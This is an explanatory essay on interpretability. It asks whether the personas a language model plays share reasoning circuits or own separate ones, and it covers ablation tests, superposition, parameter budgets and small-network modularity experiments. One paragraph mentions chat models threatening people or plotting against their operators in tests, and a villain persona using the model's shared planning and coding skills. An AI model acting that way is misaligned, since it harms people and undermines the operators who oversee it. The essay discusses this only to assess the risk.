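# Do the personas a language model plays share its reasoning circuits or own separate ones?

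## What it means for a persona to share or own a circuit

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. One model can write as many characters: a helpful chat assistant, a pirate, a physicist, a villain. A *persona* is one of these characters, with its traits, knowledge and manner. A *circuit* is a set of connected components in the network that together carry out one computation, such as adding two numbers. Suppose a user asks the chat assistant for 36 + 59, then asks the pirate, and both reply 95. We can't tell from the replies whether the network used the same adding circuit for both personas or whether the pirate has its own, formed during training.

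### The parts of a language model

A language model stores what it has learned in its *parameters*, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model writes. Text enters the model as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of *layers*. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

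*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as two blocks in a row. The first consists of *attention heads*, which move information between tokens. In "the captain lost her compass", a head can carry information about the captain to the position of "her". The second is an *MLP block* (multi-layer perceptron), whose *neurons*, simple units that respond more or less strongly to their input, process each token's vector separately. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every earlier block. This running sum is the *residual stream*, which does no processing itself but lets all the layers communicate.

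No part of this design is reserved for a particular character. The pirate's words and the chat assistant's words pass through the same layers. Some models split each MLP block into several "experts" and use only a few for each token, but Beckmann and Butlin (2026) note in *Where is the Mind?* that every token still goes through the same attention layers and that all the experts work on one residual stream. If a persona owns a circuit, it is because training happened to make some parameters matter only when that character is speaking.

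Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires the method of long multiplication, and continuing a forum argument requires some model of the people arguing. The network therefore learns to model characters before *post-training*, in which developers adjust the parameters further, largely on dialogues, to get a useful chat partner or agent. The resulting default persona is *the Assistant*, which Marks and colleagues regard as a refined version of characters the network could already play.

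Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" only for stable profiles that recur without prompting, and call a character the model is prompted to play, such as Charles Darwin, a "role". The question about circuits arises for both, so a wider sense of "persona" that covers both is more useful here.

### Features, circuits and the tests for them

The parameters stay fixed, but the numbers that flow through the network, called its *activations*, change with every input. A *feature* is a direction in the activations that stands for one concept or function, such as Texas or sarcasm. A network can store more features than a layer has neurons by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. This can make features hard to read directly. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network used to separate them by rewriting a layer's activations as a short list of active features from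 a long dictionary. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give typical dictionary sizes of 16 to 128 times the length of the model's own vectors, and warn that the rewriting is imperfect and that small errors can build up.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the circuit that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, uses to complete the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". They report that the tracing method gave them satisfying insight on only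 about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A *capability circuit* carries out a skill rather than setting tone or traits. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, seems to have a good example. *Arithmetic in the Wild* shows that when the model is asked which month falls six months after August, it adds six and eight in ordinary base ten, gets 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than counting around a circle of twelve. The same adding mechanism serves several tasks, and *a geometric calculator*, a plain-language account from the interpretability company Goodfire, calls it an "addition module". Whether different personas also share a mechanism like this has to be tested separately.

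The main test is *ablation*, in which a researcher sets a component's output to zero, or to its average value, and checks how the model's behavior changes. If the model then gets arithmetic wrong, it was relying on that component for arithmetic. Observing which components are active is weaker evidence because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, a later layer may cancel a strongly active feature. For example, a neuron that fires only when the model plays a pirate may contribute nothing to the pirate's arithmetic.

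In *steering*, by contrast, the researcher adds a feature's direction to the activations and sees how the model's behaviour changes. This can show that the feature is able to control the behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, studied a feature in Google's small Gemma 2 2B model that responds to unfamiliar names. Strong steering with it raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. But when they set the feature, at the name itself, to a value near the top of its ordinary range, the share moved by only 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error. So if strong steering with a "pirate" feature makes the model fail at maths, that does not show that the pirate persona normally uses the feature to do maths.

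### Who speaks, how they speak, and who does the sums

"Persona machinery" can mean the parts of the model that select who is speaking, the parts that supply the speaker's traits and style, or the parts that perform the computation when the speaker adds, plans or writes code.

There is good evidence that models have dedicated machinery for selecting which persona speaks. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three open models to play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. The roles differed most along a single direction, with consultants and reviewers at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. The default Assistant sat near the consultant end. In two of the models, the researchers then stopped the activations from dropping below a typical value along this direction. Harmful replies to prompts that assign the model a dangerous character fell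 by nearly 60%, while scores on tests of maths, general knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence held up. It is therefore possible to change which persona tends to speak without harming the model's skill. Because the tests measured only the restrained model's skill, they don't show which circuits the model uses for maths when it plays a bard.

Traits and style clearly also need something specific to the persona, since some part of the network must produce the pirate's vocabulary. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which used sparse autoencoders, found that role-play personas diverge further from the Assistant layer by layer, as the network adds an "immersive state" and content specific to the character.

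Hardly anyone would deny either of these. The dispute is about whether personas share the components that carry out a skill. A feature that is active only when the model plays a pirate isn't evidence either way until someone shows what the feature does.

### Three hypotheses

Under **full sharing**, all personas run the same capability circuits in the same way. The persona affects the wording and attitude of an answer, but not how the addition circuit works.

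Under **shared circuits with persona-specific control**, the model has one set of capability circuits, and persona features turn them up or down or override their results. A dunce persona could have access to a working addition circuit and still give wrong answers. Beckmann and Butlin suggest something close to this in a footnote, where they say that personas largely share circuitry and a few directions modulate how the model uses it. They reason that a model of fixed size can represent more if it reuses circuits.

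On the **persona-owned** view, some personas have capability circuits that the others do not use. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) suggests this view by treating personas as circuits that already exist in the pretrained model and that pruning, the deletion of selected parts, can isolate. But a subnetwork that carries a personality may not have its own circuits for arithmetic, so the paper's framing supports ownership of capability circuits only if separating the personalities also separates the skills.

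The hypotheses differ in what should happen under three experiments.

| Experiment | Full sharing | Shared circuits under persona-specific control | Persona-owned circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate a circuit the pirate uses for arithmetic | All personas lose about the same accuracy | Personas that rely on the circuit all lose accuracy; ablating a control feature instead changes how one persona uses it | The pirate loses accuracy and the others keep theirs |
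| Train only the pirate on a new skill | All personas gain the skill | The new circuit can serve all personas, but some may not show the skill until a prompt or steering releases it | Only the pirate gains the skill, and nothing short of further training gives it to the others |
| Delete the pirate | The voice disappears and every skill remains | The voice and its controls disappear; the circuits remain, though some may become harder to reach | Skills that only the pirate's circuits supported disappear too |

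Deleting the pirate means removing whatever makes the character available, so that no prompt brings it back.

The training experiment is the hardest to interpret. If a developer trains only the pirate on a new kind of puzzle and the Assistant then fails at it, the puzzle circuit may work only for the pirate, or it may work for the Assistant too but a control feature keeps it inactive. One check is to copy some of the pirate's activations into the Assistant's run and see whether the skill appears. This is informative only if the reply still comes from the Assistant. Copying too many activations turns the Assistant into the pirate, and the check then shows only that the pirate can solve the puzzle. Another check is to give the Assistant a few practice puzzles. If it catches up far faster than a model that never had the pirate's training, it is probably using a circuit that already exists.

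Whether personas share circuits affects how competently a model can misbehave in character. When a chat model threatens someone or plots against its operators in a test, some people dismiss the behaviour as role-play of a villain from the training text. Marks and colleagues distinguish a character's intentions from their execution, which the underlying model's abilities limit. If the villain shares the model's circuits for planning and coding, and no control feature suppresses them, it can pursue a bad plan as competently as the Assistant pursues a good one. Role-play would then explain where the behaviour came from without making it less dangerous. If the villain has to rely on its own, less practised circuits, it might bungle the plan, although it might also have skills that tests of the Assistant never revealed. The danger also depends on how often the villain appears, how long it stays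 and what the model has access to.

### Putting a number on ownership

Ablation allows a simple measure. Choose a skill and a component. Give every persona the same test before and after the ablation, and record how many points of accuracy each one loses. The component's ownership score for the pirate is then:

*ownership score = the pirate's loss − the average loss of the other personas*

In an example with invented numbers and only two personas, ablating one component takes the pirate from 90% to 40% and the Assistant from 90% to 42%. The losses are 50 and 48 points, so the score is 2 and the component is shared. Ablating a different component also takes the pirate from 90% to 40%, but the Assistant only from 90% to 85%. The losses are 50 and 5 points, so the score is 45 and the component looks owned by the pirate.

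The score should be reported with the raw losses, because a component that no persona uses scores zero, just as an equally shared one does. The score also depends on how accurate each persona was before the ablation. In another invented example, a test has four options per question, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. An ablation drops the Assistant from 90% to 25% and a weaker pirate from 45% to 25%. The Assistant's ownership score is 45, even though the ablation destroyed the skill in both personas. Personas should start from similar accuracy, or the comparison should use the share of above-chance accuracy that each one loses.

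A component can also score high because it switches on a shared circuit for one persona. Beckmann and Butlin describe some persona directions as "gateway features" that open access to many pathways already present in the weights. If the pirate reaches a shared adding circuit only through such a gateway, ablating the gateway disrupts the pirate's addition but not the Assistant's. The gateway then scores high even though it does no addition itself. To test for this, one could leave the gateway ablated and restore the adding circuit's usual input by hand. If the pirate can then add correctly again, the gateway was a persona-specific control on access to the shared circuit.

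A small drop in accuracy after ablation can also mislead, because later components can compensate for ablated ones, according to earlier findings cited by Che and Li. The extent of the ablation matters too. When Che and Li zeroed a direction that governs whether a model refuses instructions at one layer and one token, refusals fell by 5 points. Removing it at every layer and position lowered them by 45. Compensation could even make a shared component look as if it belonged to one persona. Suppose post-training had given the Assistant backup routes to an answer that the pirate lacks. Removing a component that both normally use would then hurt only the pirate. Ablating the backup routes together with the component would reveal that it is shared, because the Assistant's accuracy would fall too.

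## Why limited capacity favours shared circuits, and how far

The usual reason to expect personas to share circuits is that a network has a fixed number of parameters. A second addition circuit for a pirate persona would take up parameters that could have stored something else. The strength of this argument depends on how tightly a network can pack its circuits and how much capacity one more circuit would use.

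### Storing more features than there are dimensions

If every feature needed its own dimension, a layer whose vectors have 4,000 numbers could hold at most 4,000 features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to find out when a network exceeds that limit. Each network compressed a list of made-up features into a shorter vector and was trained to reconstruct the list from it. The last step was a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature was either zero or a random number between 0 and 1, and the researchers varied how often it was zero.

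The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can give the first feature the direction +1 and the second the direction −1. If only the first is active, at 0.8, the compressed number is 0.8. Reading it back gives 0.8 for the first feature and −0.8 for the second, which the ReLU turns into 0, so both values are right. If both features are active at 0.8, they cancel and the network loses both. But if each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only one input in 10,000. A network that used the dimension for the first feature alone would miss the second on one input in 100.

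With more dimensions, the directions don't have to be exact opposites. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other (orthogonal ones), which don't disturb each other at all, but it has room for far more that are nearly orthogonal. Nearly orthogonal directions cause *interference*, which means that when one feature is active, the readings for every feature whose direction overlaps with it shift a little.

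Whether the networks stored more features than they had dimensions depended on sparsity, meaning how rarely the features were active. A network with two dimensions and five features of differing importance kept only the two most important when all five were always active. When five equally important features were each active 5% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than dimensions, however sparse the features were.

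These are toy networks, and some of the tidiest packings came from the best of 1,000 training runs, although typical runs often looked similar. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition would probably carry over to real models but were much less sure that its geometry would.

### Computing is more expensive than storing

A circuit that does addition has to compute with its features as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features. The simple method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would handle 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, networks with 40 neurons computed absolute values for more than 40 features, with some error.

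Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, worked out how far a network can share neurons when computing a simple kind of logic. The task is to compute the AND of every pair of yes-or-no features, such as "a pirate is speaking AND the question is about sums". With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. Their construction instead links each neuron to a random subset of the features and has it respond when at least two are active. To read off one pair, the network averages all the neurons that receive both features. Since few features are active at once, other pairs rarely disturb the average.

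The number of neurons then grows far more slowly than the number of pairs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the paper's abstract gives it as about *m*^(2/3) and one of its theorems as about √*m*. Hänni and colleagues also add layers that clean up the accumulated error, which lets a deep network with *d* neurons per layer imitate a sparse logical circuit about *d*^1.5 wide. Again ignoring logarithmic factors, a network with 10,000 neurons per layer could imitate a circuit about a million wide.

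There is still limited room for separate circuits such as a pirate's adder. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that, for a broad class of tasks, computing *m′* features takes at least on the order of *m′* log *m′* parameters. For networks that make no errors, they prove this by counting parameter settings. Suppose one network design must be able to rearrange 1,000 inputs into any order, with the parameters alone determining which order it produces. There are 1,000! (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on) possible orders, and each needs its own parameter setting. Parameters that take up *B* bits allow at most 2^*B* settings, so *B* must be at least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,500 bits. A longer argument extends the bound to networks that sometimes make errors.

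In words, the parameters needed grow slightly faster than the number of features computed, and no clever packing can avoid this. (The construction for all pairs doesn't break the bound, because "every pair" is one fixed task. The bound applies when the network has to be able to compute any chosen list of pairs.)

By the same bound, a layer of *n* neurons, which has about *n*² weights, can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* features. Doubling the neurons allows roughly four times as many features, but it also roughly quadruples the parameters. If we ignore the unknown constants, 10,000 neurons with 100 million weights could compute up to about 7.5 million features. By contrast, the number of features that *n* neurons can merely represent may grow exponentially with *n*. For personas, this means that a label such as "the pirate is speaking" takes very little capacity to store, while a separate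 set of computations for the pirate requires additional parameters.

Language models seem to use their storage efficiently. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which language models stored *F* facts in roughly *F* log *F* parameters, which is close to the theoretical optimum. An adding circuit isn't a fact, so this is only indirect evidence that circuits have to compete for parameters.

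### A parameter budget

Some invented figures give a sense of scale. Suppose a skill circuit takes *P* = 10 million parameters, the control features that fit it to one persona take *s* = 10,000, and the model plays *K* = 1,000 personas. If all the personas share the circuit, the cost is:

*P + Ks = 10 million + 1,000 × 10,000 = 20 million*

If each persona owns a copy, the cost is:

*K(P + s) = 1,000 × 10,010,000 ≈ 10 billion*

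Giving every persona its own copy of a skill's circuits takes about 500 times as many parameters as sharing one copy. A model with 8 billion parameters couldn't fit all the copies, and a model with a trillion would use 1% of its parameters on that single skill. Far fewer parameters are needed if only one persona, such as the Assistant, has its own copy and the others share the original, which is the case *K* = 2 for the skill circuits.

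| Skills | Separate versions of each circuit | Cost if shared | Cost if owned | Extra cost, as a share of a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 million | 10 billion | 1% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2 billion | 1 trillion | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 10.02 million | 20.02 million | 0.001% |
| 100 | 2 | 1.002 billion | 2.002 billion | 0.1% |

Limited capacity is therefore a strong argument against a full set of circuits for every character, but a very weak one against a single duplicate set for one privileged persona. In a trillion-parameter model, one duplicate takes up a thousandth of a percent of the parameters, and a hundred take up a tenth of a percent. This conclusion would change little if the real value of *P* were ten times higher or lower.

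Even a small duplicate circuit is worth having only if it does something better than the original, such as handling the layouts in which users of a chat assistant tend to write their sums. If the Assistant's adder gave exactly the same answers as the original, its 10 million parameters would be more useful almost anywhere else. A persona could also own just part of a circuit. If the Assistant shared the first nine tenths of the adder and had its own version of the last tenth, it would need one million extra parameters.

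The budget is also based on the assumption that parameters are the scarce resource. Elhage and colleagues argue that the more basic limit is the number of arithmetic operations a model performs per token. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, developers can add neurons without adding much computation. A duplicate circuit in an expert used only for the Assistant's text would take up parameters but add almost no computation when the model writes as the pirate.

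### Superposition makes room for duplicates too

Superposition is a sign that networks are short of room, so people often cite it as a reason to expect personas to share circuits. But it also lets a network fit more in, and it works best for things that are rarely active together, as two personas' private circuits would be. Superposition could therefore also make room for separate circuits.

Elhage and colleagues tested this directly with sets of features in which only one could be active at a time. Their networks tended to let such features interfere with each other, and to use perpendicular directions for features that often occur together. A model usually writes as one character at a time, so a pirate's adder and an Assistant's adder would seldom be active at once and could use overlapping directions with little harm to either. Sharing directions would save neurons, but the network would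 still need weights for both adders.

A production model shows signs of this kind of packing. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study interference, meaning connections between features that are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour and exist only because so many features share the same narrow residual stream. They report that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. They suspected that these connections were interference but had no further evidence, so they turned to a one-layer model small enough to check. If that suspicion is right, a strong connection from a "pirate" feature to part of an adding circuit may do nothing, and a researcher who infers circuits from the weights could mistake it for persona-specific control.

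Overlap also makes ablation results harder to interpret. Suppose the pirate and the Assistant each have their own adder, and both adders use the same 500 neurons in different combinations. Ablating those neurons stops both personas from adding, so the ownership score is close to zero and the adders look like one shared circuit. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ablate particular directions across the neurons, and even that would be imprecise if the directions overlap.

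### The argument from description length

Another argument for sharing applies even when the network has room to spare. Under the principle of *minimum description length*, the best model of some data is the one with the smallest combined length of two things, the model's description and the corrections needed to recover the data from its predictions. A network with one adder and a network with a thousand identical adders predict the same text, so they need the same corrections. The network with one adder takes less to describe and is therefore the better model.

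Beckmann and Butlin's argument for reuse is about capacity. It has almost no force against a single duplicate circuit in a trillion-parameter model, but the description-length argument still favours one circuit over two.

A network's weights have no shorthand for an exact copy of a circuit, whereas a file compressor can store a copy as "the same again", which adds very little to the description. The nearest equivalent in a network is to send the pirate's numbers to the adder that already exists, which is sharing. Much as an exact copy adds little to a compressed file, it doesn't raise Adler and Shavit's bound, because it adds no new function to the ones the network must be able to compute.

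The more serious reply is that gradient descent, which trains these networks, doesn't minimise description length. At each step it nudges every parameter in the direction that reduces the prediction error on the current batch of text. That error doesn't depend on how many circuits produced the prediction. If a network has two working adders and both give 95, merging them wouldn't reduce the error. Developers often add *weight decay*, which pulls all the weights slightly towards zero and so puts some pressure on redundant circuits, but penalising large weights isn't the same as penalising long descriptions.

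This reply weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Training does get close to the optimum for facts, if the measurements that Garcia and colleagues cite are right. Adler and Shavit also report that later work found one of their efficient constructions in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. When a network is full, a wasteful circuit displaces something useful and so raises the prediction error, which pushes training towards compact circuits. When there is room to spare, that pressure mostly disappears. Linsefors (2026) makes a similar point about superposition in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, arguing that a network has no need to compress if it is big enough or if, for some reason to do with training, it doesn't learn many circuits. Description length is therefore a reasonable guide to what a full network will do but a poor one for a network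 with spare capacity, where more depends on which circuits training happens to build first.

### The 2026 dispute over mixed neurons

On the standard view, superposition leaves most neurons *polysemantic*, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. Several researchers challenged this in late 2026. Cammarata's October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if you count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation must be before you ignore it.

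The essay also gives a different account of how limited capacity affects a network. Cammarata trained versions of an image-recognition network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, not mixtures of unrelated ones. For example, one "car" neuron covered many kinds of car, and in larger versions it split into several neurons for specific kinds.

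Other work supports this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron does the same job in these two unrelated contexts, although it looks mixed if judged by its inputs.

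In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert-neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in error in 23 open models. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs on each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This suggests that a circuit in a large model could involve a great many neurons, even if each one is easy to interpret, though it doesn't refute the claim that most neurons have a single function.

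Superposition can occur in the residual stream even if every neuron represents only one feature. This follows from the definition in the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, where superposition depends only on the number of features and dimensions. Linsefors expects models to have single-feature neurons and a residual stream in superposition, partly because the residual stream needs more compression and partly because superposition everywhere would create too much noise.

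Other evidence challenges the idea that features are directions at all. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produces a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but steer towards an unrelated one when added together. If such cases are common, describing features as overlapping directions is only an approximation, and doubling the strength of a "pirate" vector may not simply make the model more pirate-like.

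If Cammarata is right, the parameter budget doesn't change, because a second adder takes the same number of weights whether its neurons are clean or mixed. But the pressure towards sharing should vary differently with model size. A small model would have one general adder for all personas, as the small image networks had one neuron for all cars. A larger model might develop variants for particular settings, possibly including the Assistant's conversations. Sharing would then be most complete in small models, which are also the easiest to study, so researchers should be careful about extending results from them to the largest models.

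Separate circuits would also be easier to find. Two private adders could no longer occupy the same 500 neurons, so ablating neurons would better test whether each persona has its own adder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. A researcher could make this comparison for a model trained to play a single persona, then ablate the neurons that changed most while each persona does the same sums.

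## When training reuses a circuit and when it duplicates it

A single addition circuit shared by every persona takes the least network capacity, but training may not produce one. This is hard to check in large language models because nobody knows beforehand which circuits to look for. It is easier in a small network, where the researcher chooses the task and knows which parts of it call for the same computation.

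### A network that adds twice

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) distinguishes two properties that are often both called "modular". A network *specialises* if it uses different weights for different functions, such as adding and multiplying. It *reuses* if it uses the same weights every time it performs the same function. A network can specialise without reusing, for example by having one set of weights for multiplication and two sets for addition. A language model would fail to reuse in this sense if a persona had its own separate weights for addition.

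To find the weights behind a function, they trained a network, froze its weights and then trained a *mask*, a list of ones and zeros that keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. Gradient descent can't adjust a yes-or-no choice directly, so during training each weight has a probability of being kept, which starts at 90%. A penalty pushes all the probabilities down, and they stay high only for weights the function needs. The mask can't rescale a weight, which limits its ability to create a function the network didn't already have.

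The main test of reuse used a network that receives four numbers below 100 and outputs the last two digits of two sums, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*. Each pair has its own input and output units, but the operation is identical, so one adder could serve both. The researchers found the weights needed for the first pair and removed them. In an ordinary feedforward network, accuracy on the first pair fell from 100% to 20%, while the second pair stayed at 94%. In an LSTM, a network that works over several steps and so could have done the sums in turn, the figures were 2% and 100%. Both networks had learned addition separately for each pair. If we treat the two pairs as two personas, the ownership scores are 74 for the feedforward network and 98 for the LSTM.

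A second experiment tested whether spare capacity explained the lack of sharing. The researchers trained a network to recognise handwritten digits in a series of tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different way. They gave the network a new first layer for each task and froze the weights that earlier tasks had used. A new first layer is enough to undo the shuffle, so every task could have used the same later layers. But the tasks shared few weights until a layer filled up. The later layers did share weights when the researchers biased each new task's mask, which selects the weights the task uses, towards the old weights. The results fit the earlier point that limited capacity encourages sharing mainly when a network is full.

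Csordás and colleagues suspect that routing is the obstacle to reuse. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring it the second pair of numbers in the right format and carry the result to the right output. Ordinary weights move and transform numbers in one step, and the networks rarely learned to move them without changing their format.

The result was different when one network had to add or multiply the same two inputs, with an extra input selecting the operation. The two functions shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the hidden layers between them. Across the experiments, sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the functions were alike.

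Personas can share a circuit more easily than the two pairs of numbers could, because personas have the same inputs, outputs and residual stream. The routing problem would return only if the model represented numbers differently in the pirate's lines.

Shared inputs and outputs don't guarantee reuse, though. Csordás and colleagues also studied networks that turn commands such as "jump twice" into a list of moves. They trained a mask on examples that contained "jump" only by itself, and in an LSTM the mask removed almost half of the output weights for the jump move. The network had apparently learned separate patterns for "jump" in combination with other words, although the same rules apply to every verb. If a persona uses a skill in unusual phrasing, training could likewise create some separate weights for that skill.

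Later work gave more support to modularity. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (*Break It Down*, 2023) pruned vision and language models and found that many solve the parts of a task in separate subnetworks. Ablating one subnetwork left the others working. This is good evidence of specialisation, but it doesn't show whether a model uses the same weights each time it solves the same part.

### Five arithmetic rules in one network

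How far a network specialises depends partly on the penalties used in training. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons on pairs of seven-bit numbers. For each pair, it had to output *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*). The network could compute the last of these by combining its circuits for addition and multiplication. During training, a sparsity penalty pushed unneeded weights towards zero.

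The researchers then switched off the weights one at a time to find, for each rule, the quarter of each layer's weights with the largest effect. When they switched off all the other weights, the network kept much of its accuracy on that rule but did worse on the rest. Important weights in the early layers tended to serve several rules, while those in the deeper layers tended to serve one. Shi and colleagues also scored how strongly the important weights' influence was concentrated on single rules. In the deepest hidden block, the median score over 30 runs was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one, while the first block stayed much less specialised.

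The form of the penalty also mattered. An L2 penalty, which is close to ordinary weight decay, shrinks weights without removing them, and produced larger, less selective subnetworks. Language models trained with ordinary weight decay may therefore not separate their skills as sharply. The five rules also had separate output units, which personas lack, and these probably helped separate the rules' subnetworks in the deeper layers.

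In one experiment, Shi and colleagues fed the adding subnetwork's answer, together with *a*, into the multiplying subnetwork, which then computed *a*(*a* + *b*) without any retraining. Computing *a*² and *ab* separately and then adding them also worked. Under the stronger penalties, both methods matched or beat the original network's accuracy on the composite rule.

The researchers connected the parts themselves, by converting each intermediate answer back into bits and entering it as a new input. This showed that the parts can be reused, but when the network computes *a*(*a* + *b*) on its own, it may not use its adder at all.

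They also tried giving one rule five times the weight in training. Favouring multiplication improved all five rules, favouring *a*² helped that rule but hurt the others on average, and favouring addition made even addition worse. Only the *a*² result is what we would expect if extra training gave the favoured rule its own network weights at the others' expense. These networks are tiny, but the results are a reason to doubt that a persona gets its own circuits simply because developers train it more than the rest.

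### Separate subspaces in the same neurons

All these tests remove individual weights, and many tests on language models remove individual neurons. Both kinds can miss a separation along directions that don't line up with single weights or neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for pairs of parts with a *double dissociation*, where ablating one part harms only the first of two tasks and ablating the other harms only the second.

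They tried three definitions of a part. The strictest was a set of neurons. The next was a set of perpendicular directions in the activations, found by rotating the axes. The loosest allowed directions at other angles. They tested these definitions on recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks from neuroscience. The main comparison was between responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger, two tasks that require quite different computations.

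| Type of neuron | Sets of neurons | Perpendicular directions | Directions at any angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, which levels off at both ends | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Higher scores mean a cleaner double dissociation. Anyone who ablated only neurons in the tanh networks would have wrongly concluded that the two tasks were inseparable. They could make the same mistake with the earlier example of two private adders in the same neurons.

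Saha and colleagues also found separate subspaces for grammar and meaning in language models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In retrieval tests, sentences close together in the grammar subspace tended to share a grammatical template, and those close together in the meaning subspace tended to be paraphrases. They didn't ablate the subspaces in the language models, so the evidence that the models compute with them separately is weaker.

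Grammar and meaning are different functions, so separating them is specialisation. To show that a persona has its own addition circuit, a researcher would have to find two subspaces that both perform addition and show that ablating each one impairs only one persona's sums.

### Faster learning against crosstalk

The experiments so far show that networks sometimes duplicate a function, but they don't show when duplication is worthwhile. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a theory from psychology, meant to explain why people can walk and talk at once but can't solve a calculus problem while writing a shopping list. If two tasks share an internal representation, practice on either one improves it, so both are quicker to learn. But the tasks can't use it at the same time without *crosstalk*, in which each disturbs the other. Separate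 representations avoid crosstalk but take longer to learn.

Sagiv and colleagues modelled an ideal agent that faces a series of trials, each of which requires α tasks. With separate representations, it does them all at once. With shared ones, it does them in turn and loses *C* units of reward on the second task, 2*C* on the third, and so on, out of a possible 1 unit per task. The two strategies are equally good when:

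*C = 2 × E[α] × (1 − r) / E[α(α − 1)]*

Here E is the average over trials, and *r* is the agent's expected total success with separate representations divided by its expected total success with shared ones. Sharing is better whenever the actual cost is below this value.

In the simulations, 70% of trials had one task and 10% each had two, three and four. That makes E[α] equal to 1.6 and E[α(α − 1)] equal to 2. If separate representations take twice as long to learn and the agent values early and late rewards equally, *r* is about 0.75 over the 1,000 trials. Sharing is then better if doing the second task late reduces its reward by less than 40%. If the agent mildly prefers early rewards, this threshold rises to about 75%.

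If every trial has exactly one task, the denominator is zero and no value of *C* makes separate representations worthwhile. Personas are close to this case because they rarely speak at once. Crosstalk requires two computations to use the same circuit at the same token. Even a dialogue between a pirate and a physicist causes little of it, because one adder can handle the pirate's sum at one token and the physicist's at another. A character who lies might cause crosstalk, if the model has to work out both the truth and a plausible falsehood before writing the next word.

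The theory assumes that shared representations are learned faster. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) derives this for networks in which *gates* turn different pathways on for different inputs. A pathway that serves many tasks is trained on all of them, so it reduces the error sooner and leaves little for the private pathways to correct. By the same reasoning, an addition circuit used by a thousand characters would be learned faster than one used only by the pirate.

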